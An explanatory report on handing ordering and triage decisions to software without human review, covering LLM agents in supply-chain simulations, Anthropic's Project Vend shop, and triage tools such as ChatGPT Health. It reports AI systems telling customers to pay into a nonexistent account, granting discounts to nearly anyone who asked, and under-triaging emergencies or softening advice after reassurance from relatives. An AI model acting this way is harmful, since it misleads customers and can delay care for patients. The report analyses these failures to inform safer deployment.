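Sales records can also mislead when the stock figure is correct. If a shop stocks 50 units and customers want 60, it sells 50, and the system counts demand as 50. The other 10 are censored demand, which does not appear in sales records because the product had run out.

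The error can grow with each new forecast. Suppose weekly demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and a shop stocks its forecast of 100 with no reserve. It sells an average of 92, because it cannot sell more than 100 in a good week but sells fewer in a bad one. If it then forecasts and stocks 92, average sales fall to 87, and after another round to 84, although demand has not changed. A reserve slows the decline because the shop runs out less often.

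One remedy is to mark the periods when a product was sold out and estimate how many more units customers would have bought. If a product sold out after ten hours of a 12-hour day, with 50 units sold and customers arriving at a steady rate, demand was about 60. An online retailer can also count how many people viewed the product's page after it ran out, which is one of the sources *Deep Inventory Management* suggests.

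The same work proves that adding more products reduces only part of the error when a company uses past data to predict how well an ordering rule would have done. More products shrink the error due to chance but not the error due to poor estimates of the missing demand, so a retailer with millions of products could still be confident in a wrong prediction.

Stock record errors also undermine the remedy, which depends on a correct record of when the shelf was empty. In the example above, the computer showed 12 units, so the system would treat the zero sales as genuine and make no correction.

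### How small changes grow along a supply chain

An ordering system's mistakes also affect its suppliers, because its orders make up part of the demand they have to meet. Suppose a shop sells four cases of beer a week and keeps an order-up-to level of three weeks' demand, or 12 cases. One week it sells eight, and the software raises its weekly forecast to eight. The order-up-to level rises to 24 cases and only four are left, so the shop orders 20 instead of the usual four.

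A wholesaler with the same rule receives an order for 20 cases instead of the usual four. It raises its level to 60 and, because it already owes its customer eight cases, orders 68 from the distributor. By the same arithmetic, the distributor orders 260 from the factory. The next week the shop orders eight, and the wholesaler, which now has far too much beer on the way, orders none.

This growth in the swings from one company to the next is called the bullwhip effect. Real systems soften it by averaging demand over several weeks. With a four-week average, the shop in the example would order 11 cases instead of 20. Averaging also makes the systems slower to respond when demand really has changed.

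### Language models in the Beer Game

Business schools have taught the bullwhip effect since the 1960s with the Beer Game, in which four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player decides how much to order. The players cannot talk to each other, deliveries take about two weeks, and only the shop sees what customers order. Players pay for the stock they hold and for orders they cannot fill.

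In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the players with language models that ordered without human review. The best arrangement cut total costs in the simulation by up to 80% compared with teams of Georgia Tech students. The choice of model mattered most. Some older models produced costs about twice as high as the students', and two broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. The best performer was a small model, Qwen-3 4B.

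The next table shows the results of 30 runs for each model. Every run had the same demand and instructions.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

A firm would get only one of these runs. If it chose GPT-5 mini for its average cost, it could pay more than twice as much, even with the same customers and instructions.

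Long and colleagues call the growth of this instability the "agent bullwhip". They compared the orders one player placed in the same week of different runs. With Qwen-3 4B, the shop's orders hardly differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also grew from week to week, because an odd early order changes the stock that every later decision starts from. The pattern remained when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so it came from the models' decisions.

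Asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer is a standard way to reduce random variation, but it did not help here, even with 100 answers per decision. The researchers conclude that the models lacked a stable ordering method and made systematic errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or overlooking beer already on its way. An order-up-to formula avoids the last error because it always subtracts stock on order.

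A budget that blocked any order an agent could not afford cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The study gives two figures for Qwen-3 4B, 3% in one part and 22% in another. The test behind the larger figure limited spending to twice total customer demand. This limit also roughly halved the variation between runs and reduced the highest cost by 45%. It was easier to set in the game than it would be in a business, because the researchers knew total demand in advance. A firm would have to base the limit on a forecast, and a tight limit would block the right response to a real rise in demand.

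Further training worked even better. Qwen-3 4B played many games with invented demand, and after each group of games the training made it more likely to repeat decisions that had led to lower costs. After training, its highest cost in 30 runs was below the untrained model's average. Adding the budget limit brought little extra benefit.

But this training used cost data from the whole supply chain, which separate companies seldom share. When the researchers trained a separate model for each player on that player's own costs, the group did worse than with no training. A wholesaler that trains its own agent to save itself money could therefore raise costs for the whole chain, at least in this game.

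Telling every player what customers had bought that week lowered costs for all four models tested. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped GPT-4o mini, an older model, but the more advanced models did worse than with the current week's figure alone.

Students are also a weak benchmark for a company deciding what to install, because its alternative is usually ordering software that already follows a formula. The comparison with people is still fair, since experienced managers did no better at the game than students in research that Long and colleagues cite.

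### Language models against a simple rule

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in another simulation. Each language model ran 20 vending machines for 180 days, choosing from 1,372 products, setting prices, ordering stock for a shared warehouse and sending staff to fill the machines. The researchers based demand on sales records from real machines but assumed how customers respond to price. The models were compared with a program that combined the cost ratio described above with weekly order-up-to levels, and chose products and prices by simple rules.

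The program and the five models each started with 40,000 yuan, and the program finished with 211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 over three runs and beat the program each time. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their 12 runs beat the program. These four still made money, so a deployer that looked only at its profits would not have noticed that a much cheaper program could have earned twice as much.

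Individual measures could mislead in the same way. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, only 0.16%, but it was one of the weaker performers, and its machines were completely empty on a quarter of the days counted across all sites.

Shi and colleagues describe four failures in detail:

- Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites with products that the warehouse had run out of, and the simulator rejected all 49 instructions. The model had looked at the total of 4,701 units in the warehouse without checking which products they were.
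- In another run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month. For one product with no sales in that time, it bought 80 more units when 2,158 were already in the warehouse.
- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to send someone to a machine that had made 5 yuan of gross profit since the previous day's visit. The visit added four units.
- GLM-5.3-Flash asked for more units than the warehouse had, corrected the mistake, and repeated the same request five days later.

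An ordinary program could block most of these with a line or two of arithmetic. The repeated request is harder to deal with, because it shows that a model can correct an error without changing the plan that caused it.

These examples show that such failures can happen, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often. Each model had only three runs in one simulated market, so even the ranking of the weaker models could change in further tests. The program's lead over those models also reflects its choice of products and prices, so the result does not test ordering alone.

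### A real shop run by a language model

Simulations let researchers repeat the same month many times, but simulated customers behave only as the designers allow. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested a real shop in *Project Vend*, letting Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose products, set prices and arranged orders, while people did the physical work.

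The model lost money. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, it began selling "speciality metal items", many of them at a loss. It passed up an offer of 100 dollars for a pack of soft drinks that cost 15 dollars online. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and, for a time, told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

An ordering formula would not have flagged the problem with the tungsten cubes, because they had no sales history and the request was a joke, so there was no demand to forecast. A simulation would probably have missed it too, unless its designers had thought of customers who make joke requests. However, Anthropic's staff may do this more than most shoppers, and one month at one shop is too little to estimate how often such losses would occur elsewhere.

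Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in a second phase later in 2025. By then the shop used newer models, had a stock system that showed what each item had cost, and made the model check prices and delivery times before it committed to a sale. Because these changes overlapped, it is not possible to tell from the shop's accounts how much each one helped. The cost check is the easiest for another deployer to copy, and it works whichever model chooses the stock.

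## Sorting emergency patients and calls by urgency

A shop can judge its ordering software from its own accounts, but a triage system's records often lack patients' outcomes. Judging triage software therefore depends on special studies, which often use the same terms for different measurements.

### Decisions at home, on the phone and at the hospital

Someone at home with stomach pain might use a symptom checker to find out where to go and how soon. The checker has only their answers to work with. On an emergency call, a dispatcher decides whether to send an ambulance, how quickly, and whether to talk the caller through resuscitation. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, write that there are often more patients who need an ambulance than ambulances available. When that happens, the dispatcher also decides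 who waits. When a patient arrives at hospital, a nurse decides how soon a doctor should see them. The nurse has the most information of the three, and can look at the patient and measure pulse, blood pressure and oxygen.

Many hospitals record the nurse's decision on a five-level scale. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes the Emergency Severity Index, which is common in the United States and runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Level 1 is for a patient who needs life-saving treatment at once, such as someone who has stopped breathing. Level 2 is for a patient who could soon get much worse, such as someone with chest pain that suggests a heart attack. The nurse sorts everyone else by how much care they will probably need. A patient who needs blood tests and a scan gets level 3, one who needs only an X-ray gets level 4, and one who needs only a prescription gets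 level 5. The Manchester, Canadian and Korean scales also have five levels but define them differently.

A patient's urgency level can change while they wait. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, based on observation of three Danish departments, found that staff negotiate urgency as they go instead of classifying each patient once. Software that produces a single level on arrival does only part of this work, and someone still has to notice when a waiting patient gets worse.

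### How software arrives at a level

Rule-based systems assign an urgency level from the answers to questions that clinicians wrote. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, tested NHS 111 online with ten invented patients. The warnings on the opening page covered three of them, including one with a suspected stroke. The other seven needed between eight and 22 questions each.

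Machine-learning triage systems usually estimate a patient's risk, then convert it into an urgency level. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), an economic evaluation whose lead author works for the vendor, describes how TriageGO does this in American emergency departments. The software uses the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and existing illnesses to estimate three risks: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that the patient will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit the patient. If either of the first two risks is above a threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the chance of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5.

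Suppose a breathless 70-year-old arrives with a fast pulse and low oxygen, and the software estimates a 12% risk of death or intensive care. If the threshold for level 2 is 10%, it recommends level 2. If the software estimated a 4% risk, it would use the chance of admission instead and might recommend level 3. These figures are invented, but the recommended level does depend on the threshold as well as on the model.

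Other systems process written or spoken language. In the study that Berthold describes, a model extracted symptoms from the clinical notes of 251,000 emergency visits. In Copenhagen, software analyzes emergency calls and recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026, writes its advice directly as text. It has no risk-score threshold that a deployer can adjust, so making it more cautious means changing its instructions or training.

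### Who decides what the right level was

To count errors, researchers need a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. They mostly use the urgency level a nurse assigned, the judgement of senior doctors, or what later happened to the patient.

The nurse's triage level is the easiest standard to test software against because every patient already has one. But using it means counting the nurse's mistakes as correct answers. Suppose nurses give too low a level to five of 50 critical patients. Software that assigns the same levels as the nurses scores 100% but misses the same five patients. If the software rates those five correctly, its score drops because the study counts each one as over-triage.

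Brown cites a study of eTriage, the tablet system for arriving patients, at two British emergency departments. It rated 10.1% of patients as less urgent than nurses did and 59.2% as more urgent. The agreement score was 0.14, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures show wide disagreement, but not whether the software or the nurses were right.

Senior doctors can settle such disagreements, but researchers often ask them about only some of the cases. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with the physicians who triaged 138 patients in Riyadh. ChatGPT's triage levels, none of which took effect, matched the physicians' in 86% of cases. A consultant who had seen neither answer then reviewed 21 cases, nearly all of them disagreements, and matched the physician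 in 13 and ChatGPT in nine. (The total is 22 because ChatGPT and the physician apparently agreed in one of these cases.) The consultant did not review the rest, so if ChatGPT and the physician both gave a patient with early sepsis too low a level, the study counted that as a success.

Training a triage model on later outcomes, such as death or transfer to intensive care, avoids using the nurse's initial judgment as the correct answer. Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019), in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, trained Swedish ambulance models to predict admission, critical care and death within two days. But good triage changes outcomes, so a patient who is assigned level 2, receives treatment in time and goes home looks like a false alarm. Admission also depends on free beds and on whether the patient has someone at home, and a model trained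 to predict admission learns the effects of these factors as well.

A patient who needs to be admitted can be less urgent than one who doesn't. An elderly woman with a broken hip will stay in hospital but can safely wait an hour if her pain is under control. A man with a severe allergic reaction may go home the same evening, but only if someone treats him within minutes.

### Where to set the threshold

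Sensitivity is the share of critical patients that a system flags. Specificity is the share of non-critical patients that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging patients raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

If 50 of 1,000 patients are critical, a system with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity misses five of them (10%) and wrongly flags 190 of the other 950 (20%). The table compares these results with those from a lower threshold on the same software.

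| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 98% |
| Specificity | 80% | 60% |
| Critical patients flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Critical patients missed | 5 | 1 |
| Other patients flagged | 190 | 380 |
| All patients flagged | 235 | 429 |
| Share of flagged patients who are critical | 19% | 11% |

The lower threshold catches four more critical patients but also flags 190 more people who are not critical, or about 48 for each extra critical patient. It is better than the higher threshold only if missing a critical patient does more than 48 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is easily true of a missed heart attack in a quiet department.

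False alarms do more harm in a crowded department because they take time from other patients. Suppose the 1,000 patients arrive over five days, one senior doctor is always on duty for urgent cases, and each flagged patient needs 20 minutes. At the higher threshold, 47 flagged patients a day need about 16 hours of the doctor's time. At the lower one, 86 a day need nearly 29 hours, but only 24 are available. The queue for urgent assessment therefore grows by almost five hours of work every day, and critical patients wait in it among the false alarms. The lower threshold finds four more critical patients, but it may delay assessment for all 49 that it finds.

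Unflagged patients also wait longer, including the critical patient the system still missed, because everyone flagged goes ahead of them. Hospitals can reduce these delays by adding staff or giving flagged patients a very quick second check, but a department that does neither may be safer with the higher threshold.

The five missed patients in this example are 10% of the critical patients and 0.5% of all patients. Researchers call both figures an under-triage rate, so two accurate studies can report very different error rates.

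### Symptom checkers with real patients

Patients in England sent 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, three times as many as two years earlier, according to *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for studies that followed real patients using automated triage in primary care, and found four. All four tools advised patients directly and followed fixed rules or decision trees. No study of a machine-learning or language-model tool met the review's criteria.

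| Tool | Patients compared | Reference standard | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omaolo, Finland | 877 | Nurse's assessment | 17.2% | 29% |
| Waiting-room prototype, Canada | 581 | Physician's triage | 2% | 27%, hospital patients only |
| "Should I see a doctor?", Netherlands | 126 | Telephone nurse's advice | 11% | 8% |
| COVID-19 checker, United States | 16 who went to an emergency department | Visit within 48 hours | 12.5% | Not reported |

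The range from 2% to 17.2% is a poor guide to which tool is safest, because the studies defined under-triage differently. The Canadian researchers counted a case only if the tool missed an urgent problem that could have led to harm. The Finnish researchers counted all 151 patients whom the tool placed below the nurse's level, however small the difference, but judged that 130 of them still received safe advice. The tool gave non-urgent advice to the other 21, or 2.4% of all patients, whose problems the nurse considered urgent. By that narrower definition, the Finnish tool, which had the highest rate, looks about as good as the tool with the lowest.

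The Dutch app under-triaged 14 of 126 people, or 11%. But the nurse judged that only about 88 of the 126 needed to call a doctor, so the app missed 16% of the people it was meant to identify.

Alamoudi and colleagues combined three of the studies and got an average under-triage rate of 5%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 92%. When they applied the same cut-off to all three, separating patients who needed a professional from those who could look after themselves, the interval narrowed to 0.8%–32.6%, which is still too wide for a deployer to plan around.

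Patients did not always follow the tools' advice. In the American study, 53% of patients the checker classed as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours. Of the Dutch users who received over-cautious advice, 60% intended to follow it. Even when a symptom checker works without human review, patients decide what to do, so its effect on hospitals depends on how many of them follow its advice.

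*Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) includes a German test of Ada, another symptom checker, on 378 people who had already come to an emergency department. Ada under-triaged 8.9% of them compared with the Manchester scale, and its advice was potentially hazardous for 5.3%. The review's abstract mistakenly presents the 8.9% as the top of a range of error reductions.

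Brown used ten invented patients for a small comparison of the rule-based NHS 111 online with language models. NHS 111 online missed one of the five emergencies, offering a patient with acute glaucoma a call from a nurse instead of sending them to hospital. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all five, but both sent a patient to hospital with a kidney infection that a family doctor could have treated. One doctor wrote the cases, ran each one once and judged the answers, so the result mainly shows what kinds of mistake to look for.

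### The test of ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health also works without human review, and far more people use it. Within weeks of its launch, about 40 million people a day were asking it for health information, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group whose researchers tested the tool.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 30 cases, each in one version with symptoms only and another with examination and test results. They ran each version 16 times, changing the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played the symptoms down, and collected 960 responses. Three physicians had set the right answers on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks,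 see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. The test was a simulation, and no patient acted on the advice.

The chatbot did worst at the two ends of the scale. It gave too low an urgency level in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It gave too high a level in 65% of responses to patients who could have stayed at home, usually by one step, but sent none of them to an emergency department. Between these extremes, it was right for 93% of the less urgent cases and 77% of the more urgent ones.

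The 52% under-triage rate repeated in news reports comes from 64 responses about just two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up dangerously in the blood. The chatbot under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in five of 32. In one asthma response, it noted an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough but said this did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

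The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery. The chatbot got all 128 responses right. Including them would have lowered the headline figure to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it. People may be more likely to bring it the kinds of cases it got wrong. Someone whose face has dropped on one side is likely to call an ambulance, while someone whose asthma has been getting worse all evening is more likely to ask a chatbot first.

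Test results raised the chatbot's accuracy across all the clear-cut cases from 55% to 78%, mostly by preventing false alarms, but did not help with emergencies. The chatbot under-triaged emergencies in 56% of responses with test results and 47% without, a difference that chance could explain. All five mistakes on ketoacidosis came in the version with blood tests, where some values were only mildly abnormal.

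In borderline cases, the advice also changed more often when a friend or relative offered reassurance, in 13% of responses compared with 3% without it. Just over half of the changes were towards less urgent care. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but their data could not rule out a gap of up to 14 percentage points in under-triage between Black and white patients. The banner with a crisis line appeared in only four of 14 cases about suicidal thoughts, and it appeared less reliably when the person had a method in mind.

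OpenAI objected that the test did not match how people use ChatGPT Health, which it said is meant for conversations in which users add detail in reply to questions, according to Digital Health Insights. The researchers answered that their cases were already clearer and more complete than what most users would type. OpenAI has also said that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). That statement may matter legally, but a user with chest pain still has to decide what to do with the answer.

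A more detailed criticism is that measured triage failures depend partly on the answer format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six advanced language models on the same four emergency descriptions. The models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original instructions, 50% when the wording was ordinary and they could answer in sentences, and 21% when the wording was the same but they had to choose one of four letters.

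All the misses in free text were recommendations to get care the same day. The scale has no level for that, so they counted as "24 to 48 hours". Most of the recommendations also depended on the patient's next message.

This criticism makes the 52% a weaker measure of danger, since care this afternoon is much better than care in two days. But the models' free-text advice, which is what people read, can still be unsafe, because same-day care can be too late for an asthma attack that several doses of an inhaler have not relieved. As the critics propose, a better test would let the model ask questions, give it scripted answers, and score only its final advice.

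### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

Randomised trials of triage software are rare. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the best, which tested software that advised dispatchers at Copenhagen's emergency call centre between September 2018 and December 2019. The software analysed the audio of calls and raised an alert when it detected signs that the patient's heart had stopped. It showed dispatchers a random selection of these alerts and hid the rest.

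Over 169,049 calls, the model recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 97.4% against 99.6%. Because only about one call in 150 concerned a cardiac arrest, this small difference meant that fewer than one in five of the model's alerts were correct, compared with more than half of the dispatchers' suspicions.

The alerts made no clear difference to how often dispatchers recognised arrests, and did not make them faster. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a gap that chance could explain. Both rates are higher than the 77.5% above because the comparison covers only calls in which the model had detected a real arrest. Dispatchers ignored some correct alerts, which is understandable when four out of five alerts are false.

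Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups. They would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, but they would also have treated 4,283 false alarms as real, and 1,519 of those calls would have received a bigger response than they did. Total ambulance dispatches would have risen by 2.7%, or 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Many cities would accept that if they had the ambulances. In a city already short of them, some of the 28 would take an ambulance from another patient.

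This calculation comes close to describing a system that acts alone, and it is more favourable than the trial's main result. The software could send an ambulance without waiting for the dispatcher to agree. But during the trial it was not running for a quarter of all calls, and it missed 15% of the arrests when it was running, so a dispatcher would still have to answer every call.

### Triage on arrival at hospital

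Hospital studies mostly report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the software rated a patient who later became critically ill as higher risk than one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies and combined the results of four that used software to predict critical illness in adults. The software's average AUC was 0.874 (95% interval 0.845 to 0.898), compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for conventional triage in the same four studies. Given 100 pairs of patients, each with one who became critically ill and one who did not, the software would rank the critically ill patient as higher risk in about 87 pairs, and conventional triage would do so in 74 to 80.

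The AUC averages a model's performance over every possible threshold, but a hospital uses only one, so a model with a higher AUC can still miss more critical patients at that threshold. Ashour and colleagues projected that AI-assisted triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer critical cases per 10,000 visits while raising 45 to 120 more false alarms. That would be three or four false alarms for each extra case found, a far better rate than in the 1,000-patient example. But the projection relies on assumed thresholds and illness rates, and no hospital has observed these results.

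Most of the evidence on accuracy also comes from old records. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) found that most of the studies it reviewed were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the model on past patients' records and no patient's triage level changed as a result.

TriageGO is an exception, because nurses used it with patients. Three American emergency departments introduced it between May 2021 and April 2023. The software recommended an urgency level and displayed the reasons for it, and the nurse made the decision. An economic evaluation compared about 83,000 visits in the 180 days before the software was introduced with 91,000 in the 180 days after.

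| Level the nurse gave | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27% | 25% |
| 3 | 49% | 40% |
| 4 or 5 | 24% | 35% |

More patients went to the fast-track areas for minor problems, and the median visit became 19 minutes shorter. After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attribute about 16 of those minutes to the software. The study had no comparison group, and the rollout overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, so the mix of patients may have changed in ways the adjustment missed.

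Shorter visits are good for everyone waiting, but they do not show that the new levels were right. Waiting times improve whether nurses who move patients from level 3 to level 4 are correcting over-triage or creating under-triage. To tell which happened, a hospital has to compare, before and after the change, how many patients at levels 4 and 5 later needed intensive care or emergency surgery.

At Mount Sinai, researchers compared a model with more than 500 triage nurses at predicting which patients the hospital would admit. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that the study covered nearly 50,000 visits at seven hospitals, and that adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy. This supports letting software reserve beds without asking a nurse. It is weak support for letting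 software set urgency, because whether patients will be admitted is a poor guide to how soon they need treatment. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment immediately but may go home the same day, while one with a broken hip will usually be admitted but can wait longer.

### How often people make the same mistakes

Human triage is the alternative to software, so its errors belong in the same comparison. Only some of the studies measured both.

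| Setting | Measure | People | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen emergency calls | Cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Copenhagen emergency calls | Other calls correctly left unflagged | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Four hospital studies, Ashour and colleagues | AUC for critical illness | 0.74–0.80 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Chinese hospital, Abdalhalim and colleagues | Patients given a wrong level | 1.2% | 0.9% |
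| Riyadh, reviewed cases | Matches with the consultant, out of 21 | 13 | 9 |

The specialised models found more of the seriously ill patients than people did, while the general chatbot in Riyadh did worse than the physicians. The Chinese result, from a study of 22,272 patients at one hospital, amounts to three fewer errors per 1,000.

Dispatchers' ability to recognise cardiac arrest also varies widely between cities. *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* examined about 200 cardiac arrests per city, starting in 2016, in which nobody had begun resuscitation before the call. Dispatchers recognised 71% of them in Copenhagen, 83% in Stockholm and 96% in Oslo. The gap between Oslo and Copenhagen is three times as large as the gap between the software and Copenhagen's dispatchers in the later trial. The two studies did not include quite the same calls,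 but software with a sensitivity of 85% could plausibly improve recognition in one city and worsen it in another. A deployer has to measure its own staff's performance before it can say that a system does better.

Studies of symptom checkers mostly do not compare their error rates with those of human staff. Three of the four primary-care studies used a nurse or physician as the reference standard, so they counted the clinician's decision as correct by definition. Physicians also set the answers in the ChatGPT Health test, with guidelines to consult and no patients waiting. A telephone nurse might also under-triage some of those asthma attacks. The 52% figure cannot show that the chatbot is worse than the service it might replace until nurses are tested on the same cases under the same conditions.

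### Why no reported harm is weak evidence

None of the four primary-care studies reported a serious injury or death caused by the software, but Alamoudi and colleagues list adverse events as "not assessed" in all four. The researchers measured agreement, accuracy or hospital visits, and none followed patients to see who became worse. The Finnish team did review its 21 most worrying cases and found that no patient's safety had suffered.

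In three of the studies, a nurse or physician also triaged the patients whose results the researchers compared. If the tool told someone with a serious infection to stay at home, that person could still follow the professional's judgement. The design rightly gave patients a protection they would not have in a service that relies on the tool alone, but it also removed most of the opportunity for the tool's mistakes to cause harm.

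Few of the patients were seriously ill. The Canadian study included only ten emergencies, and the tool recognised all ten. A tool that misses one emergency in five would still catch ten out of ten about one time in nine, so this result cannot exclude a dangerous miss rate. A study would need hundreds of emergencies to do that, so a total of a few hundred patients is too small.

The people in the studies may also differ from those who depend on the software. Someone who struggles with the language or the screen is more likely to give a wrong answer and less likely to join a study. The Dutch comparison covered 126 of 4,456 respondents. No study checked whether the tool was less accurate for older people, for example, although three recorded age.

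The evidence on systems acting alone is therefore weakest where the risk is greatest. Rule-based symptom checkers already work without review. Published rates show that they often disagree with clinicians, but the rates do not measure how many people this harms. The accuracy figures for hospital triage are better, but they come from old records or from systems that only advise. The three departments did not test TriageGO setting triage levels by itself, because their nurses could reject any recommendation after looking at the patient.

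A more limited form of automation would let software raise the urgency of a call or patient without human review, but never lower it. In Copenhagen, software could add an ambulance when it detects a cardiac arrest but not cancel one that a dispatcher has sent. A hospital could let software move a patient up to level 2 but require a nurse to move anyone down. Patients whom the software misses would then be no worse off than before, apart from the delays that false alarms cause. However, a nurse or dispatcher would still have to assess every patient, so the deployer would save almost no staff time.

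## Checking the data before the system acts

A nurse who sees a temperature of 98.6 on a form that asks for degrees Celsius will realise that someone used Fahrenheit, where 98.6 is normal. Reviewers often catch such faults without being asked, because they know things that are not in the data. A deployer that removes review loses these checks and has to replace them with automatic ones.

A model doesn't notice the mistake because it only performs a calculation on the numbers it receives. Suppose triage software gives each patient a score that starts at −4 and rises by 0.5 for each degree above 37. It then converts the score into a risk, where e is about 2.718:

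Risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

At 39 degrees the score is −3 and the risk is about 5%. At 98.6 the score is 26.8 and the risk is above 99.99999%, so the software assigns the typing error a higher risk than it could assign any real patient. With other models, the failure is harder to notice. A decision tree, which sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, would treat 98.6 like the highest fever in its training data.

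*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 publicly documented failures of AI systems. In 19 of them, no monitoring alert went off, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Published failures may not be typical of all failures.

### The order of the checks

Simple checks should run first, because a fault they miss can make the results of later checks misleading. If a shop's tills start sending prices in cents instead of euros, a drift check would show a sudden jump in prices paid, as if customers had begun buying luxury goods.

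| Check | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival and age | Today's competitor prices have not arrived | Today's prices are wrong |
| Format and units | A delivery is listed in cases instead of single items | The quantity belongs to another product |
| Plausible range | A patient's oxygen level is 980% | Someone typed 89% instead of 98% |
| Agreement between sources | The supplier shipped 100 items and the shop recorded 10 | One source copied the other's error |
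| Missing values | A patient's blood pressure is blank | Another program has replaced the blank with a zero |
| Drift | The share of patients over 70 doubles | Patients of the same age become sicker |

### Old data and misspelled colours

The first check should be when each value was measured, because a file that arrived this morning may contain old values. *Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last Mile Delivery Marketplace* (2025) describes this problem in a live advertising model. New values for some inputs took one or two days to reach the model. Each upload also replaced only the entries with new values, so out-of-date entries stayed in place.

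The developers trained the model on data delayed as much as the data it would receive in use, so that it could learn how far to trust a two-day-old figure. They also began recording the values the live model received for the inputs most affected by leftover entries. This improved accuracy but needed more computing capacity and slowed development.

*Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) proposes a maximum age for each input. The right limit depends on how fast the input changes. A patient's date of birth doesn't change, but an hour-old blood pressure reading may be useless if the patient is bleeding. The paper's tests used artificial data and a fixed decision rule, so they don't show how much a working system would gain.

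TheWrap reports that Amazon's system failed to produce stock forecasts for some basic fashion products because the data contained misspelled and non-standard colour names. Ralf Herbrich, the director of machine learning, thought white socks should be easy to forecast and ordered a review of the inputs, which found 58,000 colour categories. The system recovered once Amazon standardised the colours.

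The likely reason is that the different spellings split the sales history. If a shop sells 1,000 pairs of socks under "white", "wite" and "wht", a model may treat them as three colours, each with a short history. A check that only requires text in the colour field would accept all three. Checking against a list of approved colours would catch the misspellings but also reject a new colour until someone added it to the list.

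Amazon was lucky that the forecasts were missing. If the system had produced a low forecast for each spelling, the company might have ordered too few socks. Herbrich told Kantrowitz that when something goes wrong, vendor managers now need to work out which inputs caused it. They still need to know what a normal order looks like, even though they no longer place the orders.

### Plausible ranges and conflicting sources

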